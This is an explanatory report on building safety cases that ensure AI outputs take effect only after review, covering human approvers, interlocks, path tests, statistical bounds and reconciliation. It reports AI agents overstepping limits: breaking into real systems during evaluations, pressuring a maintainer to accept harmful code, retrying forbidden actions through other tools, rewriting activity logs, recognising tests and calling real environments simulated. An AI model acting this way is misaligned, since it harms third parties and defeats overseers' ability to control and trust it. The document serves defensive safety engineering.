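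In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) asked 46 physicians in dermatology 16 questions each. The physicians first answered alone. They then saw a language model's answer with its sources, judged whether the sources supported it, and could change their own answers. The advice helped on the whole, raising their accuracy from 70.8 to 82.6 per cent.

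In 48 cases, a physician had the right answer and the AI had a wrong one. The physicians kept their right answer in 31 of these cases (64.6 per cent) and gave it up in the other 17. When they thought that none of the AI's cited sources supported its wrong answer, they kept their own in 23 of 25 cases. When at least one source seemed to support it, they kept their own in only 8 of 23. These numbers are small, and the supportive sources were not assigned at random, so harder questions may explain part of the gap. Still, the result casts some doubt on the hope that citations will let readers catch mistakes.

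Other studies give figures that look much lower. In a randomised trial with pathologists, *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports 12 observations in which adopting wrong AI advice did harm, or 0.2 per cent of the total. But that total includes all the cases in which the AI was right. On the same basis, the 17 reversals among the dermatologists come to 2.3 per cent of their 736 decisions. A hospital can use the lower kind of figure to estimate how much harm an ordinary AI will do, but a safety case for an untrusted model needs the higher kind, which counts only cases in which the AI was wrong, because a hostile model could choose when to be wrong.

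Explanations don't solve the problem either. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a randomised study in which systematically biased AI recommendations made clinicians' diagnoses less accurate, and visual explanations did not remove the effect. The dermatologists' experience also casts doubt on the popular remedy of having people commit to their own answer before they see the AI's. The physicians all did this, and they still gave up about a third of their correct answers when the AI wrongly disagreed.

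The advice in these experiments was not meant to manipulate anyone. According to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), AI-written content can influence people as effectively as human-written content in experiments. Even equal effectiveness is a significant difficulty for a safety case. The plant should assume that its operator can resist M's reports about as well as he could resist a skilled human advocate who wrote to him every morning.

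### How often approvers catch bad proposals

An approver has an easier task than a person who takes advice, because the approver only has to accept or refuse one proposed action. Two experiments from 2026 suggest that people still accept many bad proposals.

Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, studied proposals that look harmless unless one knows what came before. In their main example, a user tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. The agent copies raw invoice rows into a file and later asks to send that file to the auditor. Both the recipient and the tool are allowed, and the request doesn't show what the file contains. The researchers divided 80 volunteers among four versions of the approval screen. Each volunteer judged 12 proposals, half of them unsafe.

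| What the approver saw | Unsafe proposals approved | Legitimate proposals approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| The details, the user's original rule and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, arranged to show the combined effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

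Better information more than halved the rate of unsafe approvals. The gain from rearranging the facts is less certain. After adjustment it was 7.9 percentage points, with a 95 per cent interval from 19.7 points better to 3.8 points worse. The volunteers were unpaid, and Hossain and colleagues did not preregister their analysis. Half the proposals were unsafe, far more than a working approver would normally see, and people who rarely see a bad proposal may well be less alert to one.

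*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) reports a preregistered study in which 113 people from outside the software industry supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond what the user had asked for. Participants who reviewed each action individually allowed 96 of 238 overreaching actions, or 40.3 per cent. Some were fairly innocent, such as a call to the airport to confirm a flight, which 30 of 34 people allowed. Without that call, the rate is 32.4 per cent, and the remaining actions they allowed include reading private messages and permanently deleting an old timesheet. These participants averaged about 8 seconds per decision.

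Another group could set standing rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, then approved 133 of the 199 excessive actions they were asked about. This group blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than the people who decided on each action individually, with a 95 per cent interval of 8.1 to 32.1 points. Yan recruited some of this group later without random assignment, which weakens the comparison a little. Participants in all the groups felt about equally in control, so feeling in control is poor evidence that an approver is catching overreach.

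People probably pay less attention at work than in an experiment. *Options, Not Clicks* (2026) surveyed 16 users before another study and found that only 3 read approval prompts carefully, while 13 chose "Always Allow" to get rid of them. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files. User review played a part in 105 of them. In 80, the user had switched on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt did not show what the command would do. Such prompts are normal, since most products in use show a raw command on a single line, according to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026).

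*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, suggests that repeated approvals may reflect fatigue and pressure to deliver rather than trust. A system that learns from past approvals what to allow automatically might therefore learn how tired its users were. The same study notes that agents look for another route after a refusal, which gives the approver another chance to make a mistake. *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) describes each prompt as a draw against an imperfect human. If an approver accepts a bad proposal with probability *p*, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds is

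1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

At the best error rate in the table, 24.2 per cent, an agent that makes five attempts has about a 75 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. If the system locks the agent out after two refusals, the chance falls to about 43 per cent, which is still too high for the argument to rely on the approver alone.

### Putting the check where the person acts

Requiring a second approval helps less than it seems to, because people tend to be fooled by the same things. If each of two people accepts 24.2 per cent of bad proposals, and their mistakes are independent, both accept only 0.242², or 5.9 per cent. But suppose half of the bad proposals are fairly obvious and each person accepts 4.4 per cent of those, while the other half are convincing and each accepts 44 per cent. Each person still accepts 24.2 per cent on average, but both now accept (0.044² + 0.44²) / 2, or 9.8 per cent.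 If a model submitted only the convincing kind to get bad proposals approved, 19 per cent of them would get past both people.

The second person adds more if she has different evidence. At the plant, a supervisor who reads M's report and agrees with the operator adds little. If she instead checks the flow meter and a fresh water sample, and M can't influence either, M's report can't mislead her. Kasneci and Kasneci (2026), in *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, recommend this kind of independent verification for high-risk actions. They also suggest that people justify important decisions in their own words, which at least makes it harder to approve something without reading it.

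An interlock is a device that physically prevents an action unless some condition holds. The plant has a manual valve so that the operator can add chlorine if the pump fails. Engineers could fit the valve with a lock that opens only when a sensor shows that the pump has stopped. The operator then couldn't open the valve while the pump is running, however persuasive M's report is. The lock is a gate on that path as long as M can't influence the sensor and stopping the pump requires approval at C. Without that approval requirement, M could recommend stopping the pump first.

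Fatigue doesn't affect interlocks, and an engineer can test them thoroughly, but they respond only to what they measure. This one can't determine whether chlorine is the right remedy for the problem. Operators will also want a way to override it in an emergency, and the override is another path. The plant might keep the override key in a sealed box that takes two people to open, and add the box to the inventory.

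Software can play a similar role. Hossain and colleagues built a monitor that tracks where each file's contents came from. It detected 89.2 per cent of 120 violations, and when it blocked actions on its own, the share of unsafe effects that one agent carried out fell from 43.3 to 5.0 per cent. Their volunteers took a different test, so these figures don't show that the monitor is better than a person. They do suggest that software should block the violations it can recognise so that people can focus on the rest.

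Some people who act on the AI's advice are outside the operator's control. If the online shop's model tells a customer how to install a gas heater, the shop can't supervise her work or fit an interlock in her kitchen. It can only review the answer, restrict what the model may say about heaters, or have the model refuse such questions. For a public service with many users, this part of the safety case will consist mostly of residual paths.

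### When a human approver counts as a gate

A person who acts on the AI's advice is part of a path from its output to a real-world effect. Whether an approver is a gate depends on the three properties that Anderson required of a reference monitor, applied to a person.

For approval to be **always invoked**, the action must be impossible until the approver agrees. This rules out automatic approval and sending the approver a list after the payments have gone out. The approver also needs enough time to decide. At 33 seconds a decision, one person can handle about 110 proposals an hour without a break, and the 10,000 proposals in He and Yu's test would take more than 90 hours. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends limiting each reviewer's load and pausing less important agents when the queue exceeds that limit.

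For human approval to be tamperproof, the model must not control what the approver sees, including the record of earlier steps, and should have no other contact with the approver. The approver also needs the authority to refuse. Kasneci and Kasneci observe that human review fails when reviewers lack time, evidence or authority, even though the organisation can still say that a human was involved.

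Nobody can analyse a person as completely as a small program, so the developer has to verify reviewers' reliability by measuring it. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* suggests slipping known bad proposals into the normal stream and counting how many the reviewers catch. The result can change if the reviewers or their workload change.

When the plant's operator reads M's report and enters a dose, he is only a path. If C holds a dose command and shows him the exact figure beside a meter reading that M can't influence, he is a gate for that command. The plant has to measure how often he makes mistakes in that role. Mediation is then complete, but the dose may still be unsafe, because an approver like those in the experiments would let through a quarter or more of the bad commands. Since poisoned water is so serious, the plant should count on him only to reduce the risk and rely on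 a fixed limit at C to prevent a poisonous dose.

An AI agent sent a software maintainer misleading messages urging them to accept a harmful change, which shows why contact between the model and the approver matters so much. The UK's AI Security Institute had given the agent internet access and switched off the model provider's cybersecurity safeguards to measure the most that AI agents could do in cybersecurity. According to Lu and Bengio, the agent kept pressing the maintainer after the harmful code was discovered. The case is evidence that an agent will apply such pressure under these conditions, but it provides little evidence of how often the pressure would work.

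The change could not enter the project without the maintainer's approval, but the agent could write to the maintainer directly, and a refusal did not end the conversation. The agent's developer could not have fixed this on the maintainer's side, because the maintainer worked for someone else and had never agreed to act as a safeguard. The developer can control what leaves its own system, so if an agent can message outsiders, a safety case should treat each message as a proposed action that needs approval before it is sent, and should not rely on the recipient to say no.

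## Testing whether effects can occur without review

Every safeguard described so far, from a valve lock to an approval screen, depends on the system running as its developer believes it does. Five kinds of test can check this. The table starts with the tests that prove the most about what they cover when they pass. Later tests prove less but can reveal paths that nobody thought to list.

| Test | What a pass shows | What it cannot show |
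|---|---|---|
| Machine-checked proof of a component | The component meets its specification for every input, if the proof's assumptions hold | Whether the assumptions hold, or whether some path avoids the component |
| Automated exercise of each listed path | Each listed path met the gate in the version tested | Anything about unlisted paths |
| Comparison of the running configuration with the documented one | The settings compared were the same at that moment | Whether the documented configuration is safe, or what changes later |
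| Independent adversarial testing | These testers found no bypass with the time and access they had | That no bypass exists |
| Reconciliation of observed effects with recorded approvals | Every effect on record had an approval | Anything about effects that nobody recorded |

### Proofs and path tests

A proof covers inputs that no tester would think of trying. Suppose engineers prove that the online shop's executor never pays a refund without a valid signature from the gate. The proof assumes that only the gate holds the signing key and that the running program is the one they analysed. Someone has to check each assumption with a separate, weaker test, by searching the shop's machines for copies of the key and comparing the running program's fingerprint with that of the proved version. Even seL4's proof relies on assumptions about hardware that others have to check. A proof about the executor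 also doesn't cover the billing program, which pays refunds without going through the executor.

An engineer can test the listed paths with a program that sends a harmless action down each one and checks whether the gate received it. A stricter version sets the gate to refuse everything and checks whether any effects still occur. If the shop tries this on a test copy of its system and a complaint still produces a refund overnight, the refund was issued without the gate's approval. Both versions cover only the listed paths, a limitation they share with Son's harness.

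### Thirteen experiments on coding agents

*Ring-0 by Default* illustrates how much care such tests need. Li and colleagues began by judging how each of their 116 operating-system mechanisms fares in today's agents.

| Verdict | Meaning | Mechanisms |
|---|---|---|
| Isomorphic | Works essentially as in an operating system | 11 |
| Degraded | Exists, but its protection depends on the model's cooperation or on a check that another path avoids | 26 |
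| Missing | The researchers found no counterpart | 65 |
| Mutated | Exists, but works so differently that the usual reasoning about it fails | 14 |

They consider "degraded" the most dangerous verdict, because the system appears to be protected. They based the verdicts for 84 of the mechanisms on their own analysis of documentation and design. They tested 25 others in thirteen experiments on the coding agents Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI, giving priority to mechanisms whose documentation didn't make clear whether program code or only a written instruction enforced a limit.

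Each run took place in a fresh container, an isolated environment with no internet access, and all three agents used the same language model. In some runs, a script replaced the model and requested the action directly, which showed whether the agent's software would block it regardless of what a model decided. In the others, the model chose what to do, and the researchers repeated each of these runs five times. They judged the results from the files and processes left in the container, not from what the agent reported. This precaution was useful because one agent reported that it had stopped a task while the process was still running. The researchers counted an action as blocked only after confirming that the agent had attempted it.

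The experimental results matched the analysis for 16 of the 25 mechanisms and made it more precise for 7. For the other two, the verdict changed from missing to degraded.

The scripted runs showed that most of the agents' tools would overwrite a file that someone else had changed in the meantime. With a real model, the other person's change survived in all 99 valid runs, because the model reread the file or only added to it. A developer who tested only with the real model would have concluded that the file was protected, when its safety depended on the model's behavior, which might change with the next update.

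Li and colleagues also tested two monitors that use a language model to approve or refuse actions. When that model crashed or gave an unusable answer, both monitors refused the action in all ten combinations tested. The researchers did not try to deceive the monitors into approving something harmful, so the result is evidence only about how the monitors handle these failures.

The tested mechanisms were not a random sample, and each result applies to one version of one product. With only five repetitions, an outcome seen in every run could still have a true rate as low as 57 per cent at the 95 per cent confidence level, so the researchers report only that they found no exception.

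### When the configuration contradicts the stated isolation

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) explains the configuration error that let its Claude models break into the systems of three organisations. An outside partner had built the test environments. According to their instructions, the models had no internet access, but they did, and neither company knew. Anthropic attributes the error to a misunderstanding between the two companies.

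Someone could have caught this by checking the running system against its documents and trying to open a connection from the test machines. Comparing the documents with each other would not have helped, because they would have repeated the same mistaken belief. The engineer needs to start from what the system actually does, which at the shop means asking the bank which keys are active and trying the connections that the documents forbid.

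Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledges that the company had relied largely on one layer of defence, the configuration. Anthropic now asks outside testers to verify the isolation before every evaluation and to have the model try to escape first, under close supervision and without internet access. It also wants limits written as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", instead of as statements about the environment that may be false.

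The comparison has to include everywhere the model runs. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the filters were off for eleven months.

A system can also match its documents and still be unsafe. Internet access was deliberately enabled in the UK AI Security Institute's tests of Claude Mythos 5, so comparing the system with its documents would have revealed no mismatch. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of the 43 runs, the model went beyond the intended scope of the test in ways that affected real people and organisations.

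### Independent attackers

People who did not build the system are more likely to question its diagram. They should list the paths themselves before reading the developer's inventory. They should also record how long they worked, what access they had and what they tried, because finding no unreviewed path in two months with the source code is much stronger evidence than finding none in two days with the public interface.

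A small number of runs can also miss overstepping by chance. If the true rate in the AISI tests was 9 in 43, a tester who stopped after ten runs would have had about a 10 per cent chance of seeing none.

A test can cause the effect it is meant to rule out, as happened in the incidents at Anthropic and AISI. Testers should therefore run the first attacks on a copy of the system that is not connected to real money, water or people. If the copy passes, they must also compare its configuration with the real system's, because the two may differ.

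Testers can also replay past incidents against new safeguards, as Anthropic did with the three break-ins. Its new live monitors reliably caught the behaviour, and the classifiers that block dangerous actions in its coding product would have stopped two of the three. But a monitor that reviews a model's written reasoning afterwards would have missed Mythos 5's break-in, because the model argued persuasively in its reasoning that the environment was simulated. A gate that takes the model's explanation as evidence may have the same weakness.

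### What 3,000 clean trials allow

Path tests and attacks both produce counts of trials, and people easily read too much into a count with no failures. Let *p* be the chance that one trial causes an unreviewed effect. The chance that *n* independent trials cause none is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95 per cent upper bound is the value of *p* at which a clean result would happen only 5 per cent of the time:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3 / *n*.

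After 3,000 trials with no unreviewed effects, the upper bound on the failure rate is about 0.1 per cent. A system that failed at that rate would cause about 1,000 unreviewed effects in a million actions.

| Clean trials | 95% upper bound | Unreviewed effects still possible per million actions |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | About 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | About 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | About 100 |
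| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | About 1 |

A shop that handles 1,000 refunds a day would need more than eight years of clean operation to reach the last row. If one trial causes an unreviewed effect, the repaired system needs 3,000 new trials. The team can't drop the failed trial and report the other 2,999 as clean.

The trials must also be independent. Suppose the 3,000 trials consist of 30 scenarios repeated 100 times each, and each scenario turns out the same way every time. The team then has only 30 independent results, and the bound rises to 9.5 per cent.

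Reviewing a sample of past runs can also miss rare events. Before the incidents, Anthropic mostly ran automated reviews on a sample of its evaluation transcripts after the fact. In July it searched 141,006 runs and found break-ins in six. A random sample of 3,000 of those runs would have missed all six about 88 per cent of the time.

### Agents that search and models that recognise tests

The bound applies only to the mix of cases in the test. If case *i* makes up a share *qᵢ* of the trials and leads to an unreviewed effect with probability *fᵢ*, the trials measure

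*p* = Σ *qᵢ* *fᵢ*.

An untested case has *qᵢ* = 0, so it adds nothing to the sum even if it always leads to an unreviewed effect. This does little harm if the case is just as rare in service, but an agent that looks for ways around obstacles can make it common.

Suppose there are 10,000 possible routes to an effect, and one of them lacks a check. In 3,000 trials that each try a route at random, there is about a 74 per cent chance that none will find the unchecked route. An agent that tries a new route after every refusal is certain to find it within 10,000 attempts, and a capable agent will probably need far fewer.

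Current agents do search in this way. In all five of Li and colleagues' real-model runs with one coding agent, the model made a forbidden file change through another tool. In four of those runs, it did so after the first tool had refused. Better models may search more. The US standards agency NIST cites research in which models took versions of standard tests that were impossible to solve honestly, and more capable models generally cheated more often. The trend isn't uniform, though. In a simulated exercise that Anthropic built, the only solution lay outside the permitted scope. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80 per cent of runs, while the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so in roughly 30 per cent.

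The bound is also unreliable if the model can recognise tests. Suppose a model behaves well whenever it recognises a test, and it recognises 90 per cent of them. Only 300 of the 3,000 clean trials then provide evidence about its behaviour in service, and the bound rises from 0.1 to 1 per cent. The tester usually doesn't know how often the model recognises tests, so she can't make this correction. Willison (2025) quotes Anthropic's documentation for Claude Haiku 4.5, in which Anthropic withheld the full results of one set of tests because the model had often remarked that it was being tested. Anthropic did not trust those results to represent the model's behaviour in real situations.

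The opposite mistake is also possible. Mythos 5 repeatedly described the real internet as a simulation while it attacked real systems. Anthropic first took such statements to reflect the models' beliefs, but later concluded that the models' reasoning was biased towards calling the environment simulated, despite considerable evidence that it was real. In the simulated exercise, the newer models took harmful actions only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated, so Anthropic is cautious about what the results imply for real systems.

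A developer can test mediation with a script, because whether an action reaches the gate doesn't depend on why the model proposed it. Scripted tests also involve no model that could recognise it is being tested. The developer needs the real model mainly to find routes that the script doesn't cover.

### Matching effects to approvals

Reconciliation starts from the effects and doesn't require a list of paths. Accountants use it to check a company's books against its bank statements. The shop matches each payment that left its account to an approval by the gate and investigates every payment that has no approval.

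Suppose the bank statement for one Monday lists 52 payments, and the gate's log lists 50 approvals. The shop matches the entries individually by order number and amount, using each approval only once. It finds 47 matches, 5 payments without an approval and 3 approvals without a payment. Comparing only the totals would have suggested that two payments lacked approval.

| Payment without an approval | What the shop finds |
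|---|---|
| Refund of £18 | The billing program paid it because of the model's complaint label |
| Refund of £25 | The billing program again |
| Refund of £60 | A member of the support staff entered it as urgent |
| Delivery charge of £7 | The model had ordered a replacement parcel |
| Refund of £400 | The gate had approved £40 for this order |

One of the three unused approvals is the one for £40, and the bank will pay the other two on Tuesday. The totals were misleading because

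payments − approvals = unmatched payments − unmatched approvals,

or 52 − 50 = 5 − 3. Even equal totals can hide unapproved payments if the same number of approvals go unused.

A real statement would also include wages and rent, which never go to the gate. The shop can match them to other authorisations, but this misses some of the model's influence. For example, when the finance manager pays a refund because of a spreadsheet compiled from the model's labels, the payment matches her own authorisation, so the shop has no reason to investigate it.

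The model must not be able to tamper with either record. Li and colleagues found that two of the three coding agents could rewrite their own activity records when run in their most permissive mode, and agents in the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident developed ways to make such records show the wrong command. Lu and Bengio propose a monitor that receives copies of an agent's actions and network traffic through a one-way channel and reports to someone independent. The monitor never queries the agent or writes anything the agent can read, so the agent has little sign that it is being watched.

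The shop can check that its reconciliation works by making a few unapproved payments to itself and seeing whether the comparison flags them.

Reconciliation misses any effect that nobody measures. The bank statement doesn't show that the model disclosed a customer's address, or that a refund the shop owed never went out. Measuring too coarsely has the same result. Suppose the water plant's meter records hourly averages, and the chlorine stands at 9 milligrams per litre for two minutes and at 3 for the other 58. The recorded average is

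(2 × 9 + 58 × 3) / 60 = 3.2,

which is below the limit of 4. The plant would find no change to investigate, although the water was at more than twice the safe limit for two minutes.

### How long discovery can take

If the shop reconciles its account every morning, a bypass that moves money can stay hidden for about a day. Anthropic's disclosures show how much longer a bypass can stay hidden when nobody routinely compares effects with approvals.

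| Event | When it happened | When Anthropic found it | How Anthropic found it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Break-in by an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | January 2026 | August 2026 | While collecting transcripts for outside investigators |
| Earliest of the break-ins disclosed in July | April 2026 | 24 July 2026 | In a review prompted by OpenAI's disclosure of its own incident |
| False tip to the Philadelphia police | 18 July 2026 | 28 September 2026 | In its own test logs |

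Anthropic found the January break-in last because the July review had used an AI agent to search for relevant transcripts, and the search missed some of them. The office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, had asked which period and models the 141,006 runs covered, and whether the three incidents were the only ones. The January break-in was a fourth. A count of clean runs is only as reliable as the list of runs it is based on, and that list can have gaps, as an inventory of paths can. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. It found no further incidents as serious as these four.

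Organisations affected by an AI's actions can't be relied on to notice and report them. Anthropic reached two of the three victims of the break-ins disclosed in July, and neither had noticed anything.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) covers less serious cases, including submitting sensitive forms and working around restrictions on data. Some occurred on US government websites, and the report rates the cases' real-world impact as minimal. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that in the Philadelphia case, Claude Haiku 4.5 was told to invent and perform example tasks on randomly selected web pages. The model used the form on a page about an unsolved murder to send the police a tip. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) says its instructions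 ruled out logging in, buying anything and submitting "anything destructive", but not submitting forms. Anthropic has since switched off live internet access for its internal evaluations until it confirms that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour.

Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026) dates the discovery to 28 September, 72 days after the model sent the tip. An AI developer can't normally inspect police records, so it has to record every request that leaves its own systems and match each one to an approval. That would have revealed a form submission that nobody had approved, but not what happened to it afterward. The tip had ended up in spam, and the police didn't know about it until Anthropic told them in October.

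## Writing, judging and maintaining the safety case

A proof, a path test and a clean reconciliation each support a different part of the claim that nothing an AI produces takes effect without review. The safety case joins them into one argument and shows which parts still depend on assumptions.

### A case for the water plant

Suppose the water-treatment plant has adopted most of the safeguards discussed so far:

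- The dosing controller C and the booster pump B hold every dose change, whoever requests it, until a duty supervisor approves the exact figure. She sees the figure beside a meter reading that the model M can't influence, and she doesn't receive M's reports.
- A lock keeps the manual valve V shut unless the main pump has stopped. Stopping the pump also needs approval at C.
- Only registered programs can read M's schedule file.
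- Fixed limits allow the pump to add at most 3 milligrams of chlorine per litre, the valve 1 and the booster 1.

The top claim is that, except through two listed residual paths, no output of M or of any process running for M changes the chlorine dose unless C, V or B allowed the change beforehand. The claim covers the period from the day the plant connects M until the plant has deleted or reviewed everything M wrote. Six sub-claims support it.

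| Sub-claim | Status | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Direct commands: C changes the pump's dose only with an unused approval for that exact figure | Proved | Machine-checked proof of C's program |
| Other software: only the scheduling program P and the booster B receive M's schedule, and neither can change the dose without approval | Measured | Register of readers; a test in which C and B refuse everything and no dose changes |
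| People: the operator cannot change the dose alone | Measured | Monthly tests of the valve lock; trial commands entered without approval |
| Side channels: M cannot affect a dosing device except through its listed outputs | Assumed | List of what each device can observe; separate hardware for C and B |
| Inventory: no path is missing | Assumed | Separate forward and backward searches; daily matching of dose changes to approvals |
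| Cut: C, V and B together cut every listed path | Proved | Exhaustive search of the graph |

"Proved" means that the sub-claim follows if its assumptions hold. Each assumption needs an owner who will notice if it becomes false. The table gives job titles, but a real safety case should name people.

| Assumption | Owner | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| C runs the program that the engineers proved correct | Control engineer | The program's fingerprint changes |
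| Nothing reads the schedule except through the registered service | IT manager | A program opens a copy of the file |
| The supervisor receives nothing from M | Operations manager | Somebody forwards her a report |
| The limits of 3, 1 and 1 hold physically | Maintenance engineer | A quarterly flow test exceeds one of them |
| No important path or side channel is missing | Head of safety | The dose changes without an approval |

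A reviewer then raises four defeaters:

- **Any program can read the nightly backup of the schedule.** The plant encrypts the backup so that only the registered service can open it.
- **M can delete a filter closure, so that nobody proposes the lower dose it requires.** P now sends C a dose every day, changed or not.
- **In an emergency, two people can take the override key and open the valve while the pump is running.** With the booster on as well, the total could exceed the safe limit of 4 milligrams per litre. Engineers rewire the key box so that opening it switches off the booster.
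- **The supervisor has lunch with the operator, who has read M's report.** She may hear M's argument second-hand. This defeater stays open, and the plant measures its effect by slipping known bad proposals into her queue.

The override is a residual path because M's report might persuade two people to use the key. The other is the valve when the pump has stopped. The lock then lets the operator open the valve but doesn't control how far, so M's advice can still affect the dose by up to 1 milligram per litre.

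The total dose stays within the safe limit both in normal operation and when the override is in use. Let *p*, *v* and *b* be the doses from the pump, valve and booster. In normal operation the lock prevents the pump and valve from running together, so the total is at most max(*p*, *v*) + *b* ≤ 3 + 1 = 4. With the override in use, *b* is zero and *p* + *v* ≤ 3 + 1 = 4. Both bounds would hold even if the supervisor approved everything. They don't protect against too little chlorine, which needs its own alarm and claim.

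The top claim needs all six sub-claims, so doubts about them accumulate. If a reviewer gives each a 5 per cent chance of being false, the chance that at least one is false is about 26 per cent if the errors are independent, and could be as high as 30 per cent if they are not. If she thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that the inventory is incomplete, even perfect proofs of the other sub-claims leave at least that much doubt about the top claim. The plant would therefore gain more from another search for paths than from a second proof about C.

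### Published cases and templates

Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) published a complete safety case for an AI system in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, and it shows how much evidence such a case needs. The case is for RobotCorp, an invented company whose robots work beside people. RobotCorp wants an agent based on Google's Gemini 2.5 to write its software. The top claim is that the agent has less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing unacceptable harm over three months. Unacceptable harm means a loss of more than $10 million, any death, or more than one casualty.

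The case splits this allowance equally between harm that involves human malice and harm that does not, so each gets 1 in 20,000. It then splits the share without malice equally between the agent's mistakes and its scheming, meaning the covert pursuit of aims that conflict with the company's, so each gets 1 in 40,000. A scheming agent could cause harm through the code in RobotCorp's products or by other routes, such as the company's finance systems, its contracts or the evidence for the safety case itself.

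This last division helps with mediation because it makes the author consider routes that a review of the agent's code would never cover. However, Barrett and colleagues state that they have not yet set each route's share of the allowed risk. The bound for the product-code branch, below 1 in 40,000, currently uses up the whole allowance for scheming and leaves nothing for the other routes.

An earlier safety case by Google DeepMind assumed that oversight designed for human employees would work equally well on an AI. Barrett and colleagues also dropped this assumption because no measurement could count against it. They replaced it with a target for the share of deliberately planted harmful changes that the review process must catch. They assume an adversary that codes at least as well as the company's best reviewer and can read the whole review process.

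Much of the evidence in the case is marked "to be gathered", and 17 of its 18 listed defeaters remain unresolved. The case therefore supports a decision to fund more safety work, but not a decision to deploy the agent, which is an honest use of an incomplete case. Writing the case also improved the design. There was no workable argument for RobotCorp's original plan, so the team narrowed the agent's use and added controls, much as the water plant rewired its key box in response to the override defeater.

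A company that buys its model doesn't receive the developer's own oversight with it. Google DeepMind's safety case, for example, covered use inside Google and relied on Google's oversight. Barrett and colleagues recommend that developers supply a safety case for the model as a component, listing the conditions under which its claims hold. Makers of safety-critical parts in other industries already do this.

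The wording of a claim can also leave out paths. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) offers reusable templates from CSIRO, Australia's national science agency. One type of claim limits what a system can do, such as "System X cannot issue direct actuation commands to industrial equipment". M satisfied that claim before the plant had any of its new safeguards, because every command went through the gate and C ran the pump. But the word "direct" excludes most of the paths that matter here, since M could change the water through the schedule and the operator.

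Another of their examples is the inference that a system without external network access cannot leak sensitive data. The inference fails if a person copies the system's answers into an e-mail, or if a program with network access reads its files. The templates help an author match claims with suitable arguments and evidence, but the author has to get the list of paths from elsewhere.

The templates address three weaknesses that Lee and colleagues found in 112 studies of safety cases. Authors often claimed that a system was no worse than some baseline without establishing that the baseline was safe. Many did not state how independent, recent or reproducible their evidence was. At most a tenth of the studies connected their claims to monitoring after deployment. This last weakness is probably the most serious for a mediation case, since a new path can appear at any time.

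A standard for gates can support one sub-claim in detail. The specification by Wu and colleagues defines four levels of conformance. Level 0 requires a clear decision to allow or refuse, and level 1 ties that decision to one exact action. Level 2 adds an authorisation that works only once, and level 3 adds independent checking of the decisions. A product must reach level 2 before its maker can claim conformance for the release of actions.

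Even then, conformance covers only the declared interface and does not show that there are no other routes to the same effect. Wu and colleagues prove that every protected action performed through the interface had a valid approval for exactly that action. The proof assumes complete mediation, meaning that every protected action requires the approval, and also that the executor performs what the gate approved. They point out that without complete mediation there is an immediate counterexample, in which the action takes another path.

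Their test program matched the specified result in all 34 fixed cases and all 15 checks of changed or expired approvals. At the plant, similar results for C would support the sub-claim about direct commands. But the results would be the same even if the booster had no check at all, so a supplier's certificate of conformance cannot replace the inventory.

### Questions for a reviewer

A weak safety case often looks complete because its author answers only the questions that the design handles well, but the reviewer can ask the others.

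| Question | Answer that should worry the reviewer |
|---|---|
| What single event would prove the top claim false? | "A serious incident" |
| Which outputs and effects does the claim leave out? | "None", with no list of what it includes |
| Who else searched for paths, and what did they add? | Only the team that built the gate made a list |
| What does each proof assume, and who checks it? | The supplier has a certificate |
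| What could make two safeguards fail together? | They come from different companies |
| Did the model write or edit any of the evidence? | It only summarised the test logs |
| What may the model do in each service it can reach? | A list of permitted addresses |
| How many planted bad proposals did the approvers miss? | All approvers have had training |
| Which recorded effects have no approval? | Nobody has compared the records |

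The question about permitted actions reflects a distinction made by the industry group Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI). Containment determines whether an agent can reach a resource, and authorisation determines what it may do there. CoSAI considers both essential and uses the Australian gym booking to show what happens with containment alone. The agent had permission to contact the booking service, but nothing restricted it to its own user's reservation.

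The question about evidence comes from RobotCorp's case. If the agent helps write the tools that check its code, the tools may all miss the same faults. The agent's short description of a change can also draw a reviewer's attention away from the part that matters. Barrett and colleagues also note that only a policy, not a technical barrier, keeps the agent out of the safety case, so forbidden use might go undetected.

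A reviewer can also test the person who will sign the safety case. Barrett and colleagues suggest planting an error in the argument and asking the signer to find it, or asking the signer which claims would fail after a model update. They have not tried these tests, but the tests seem worthwhile now that an AI can produce a convincing safety case that nobody in the organisation understands.

### Changes that must reopen the case

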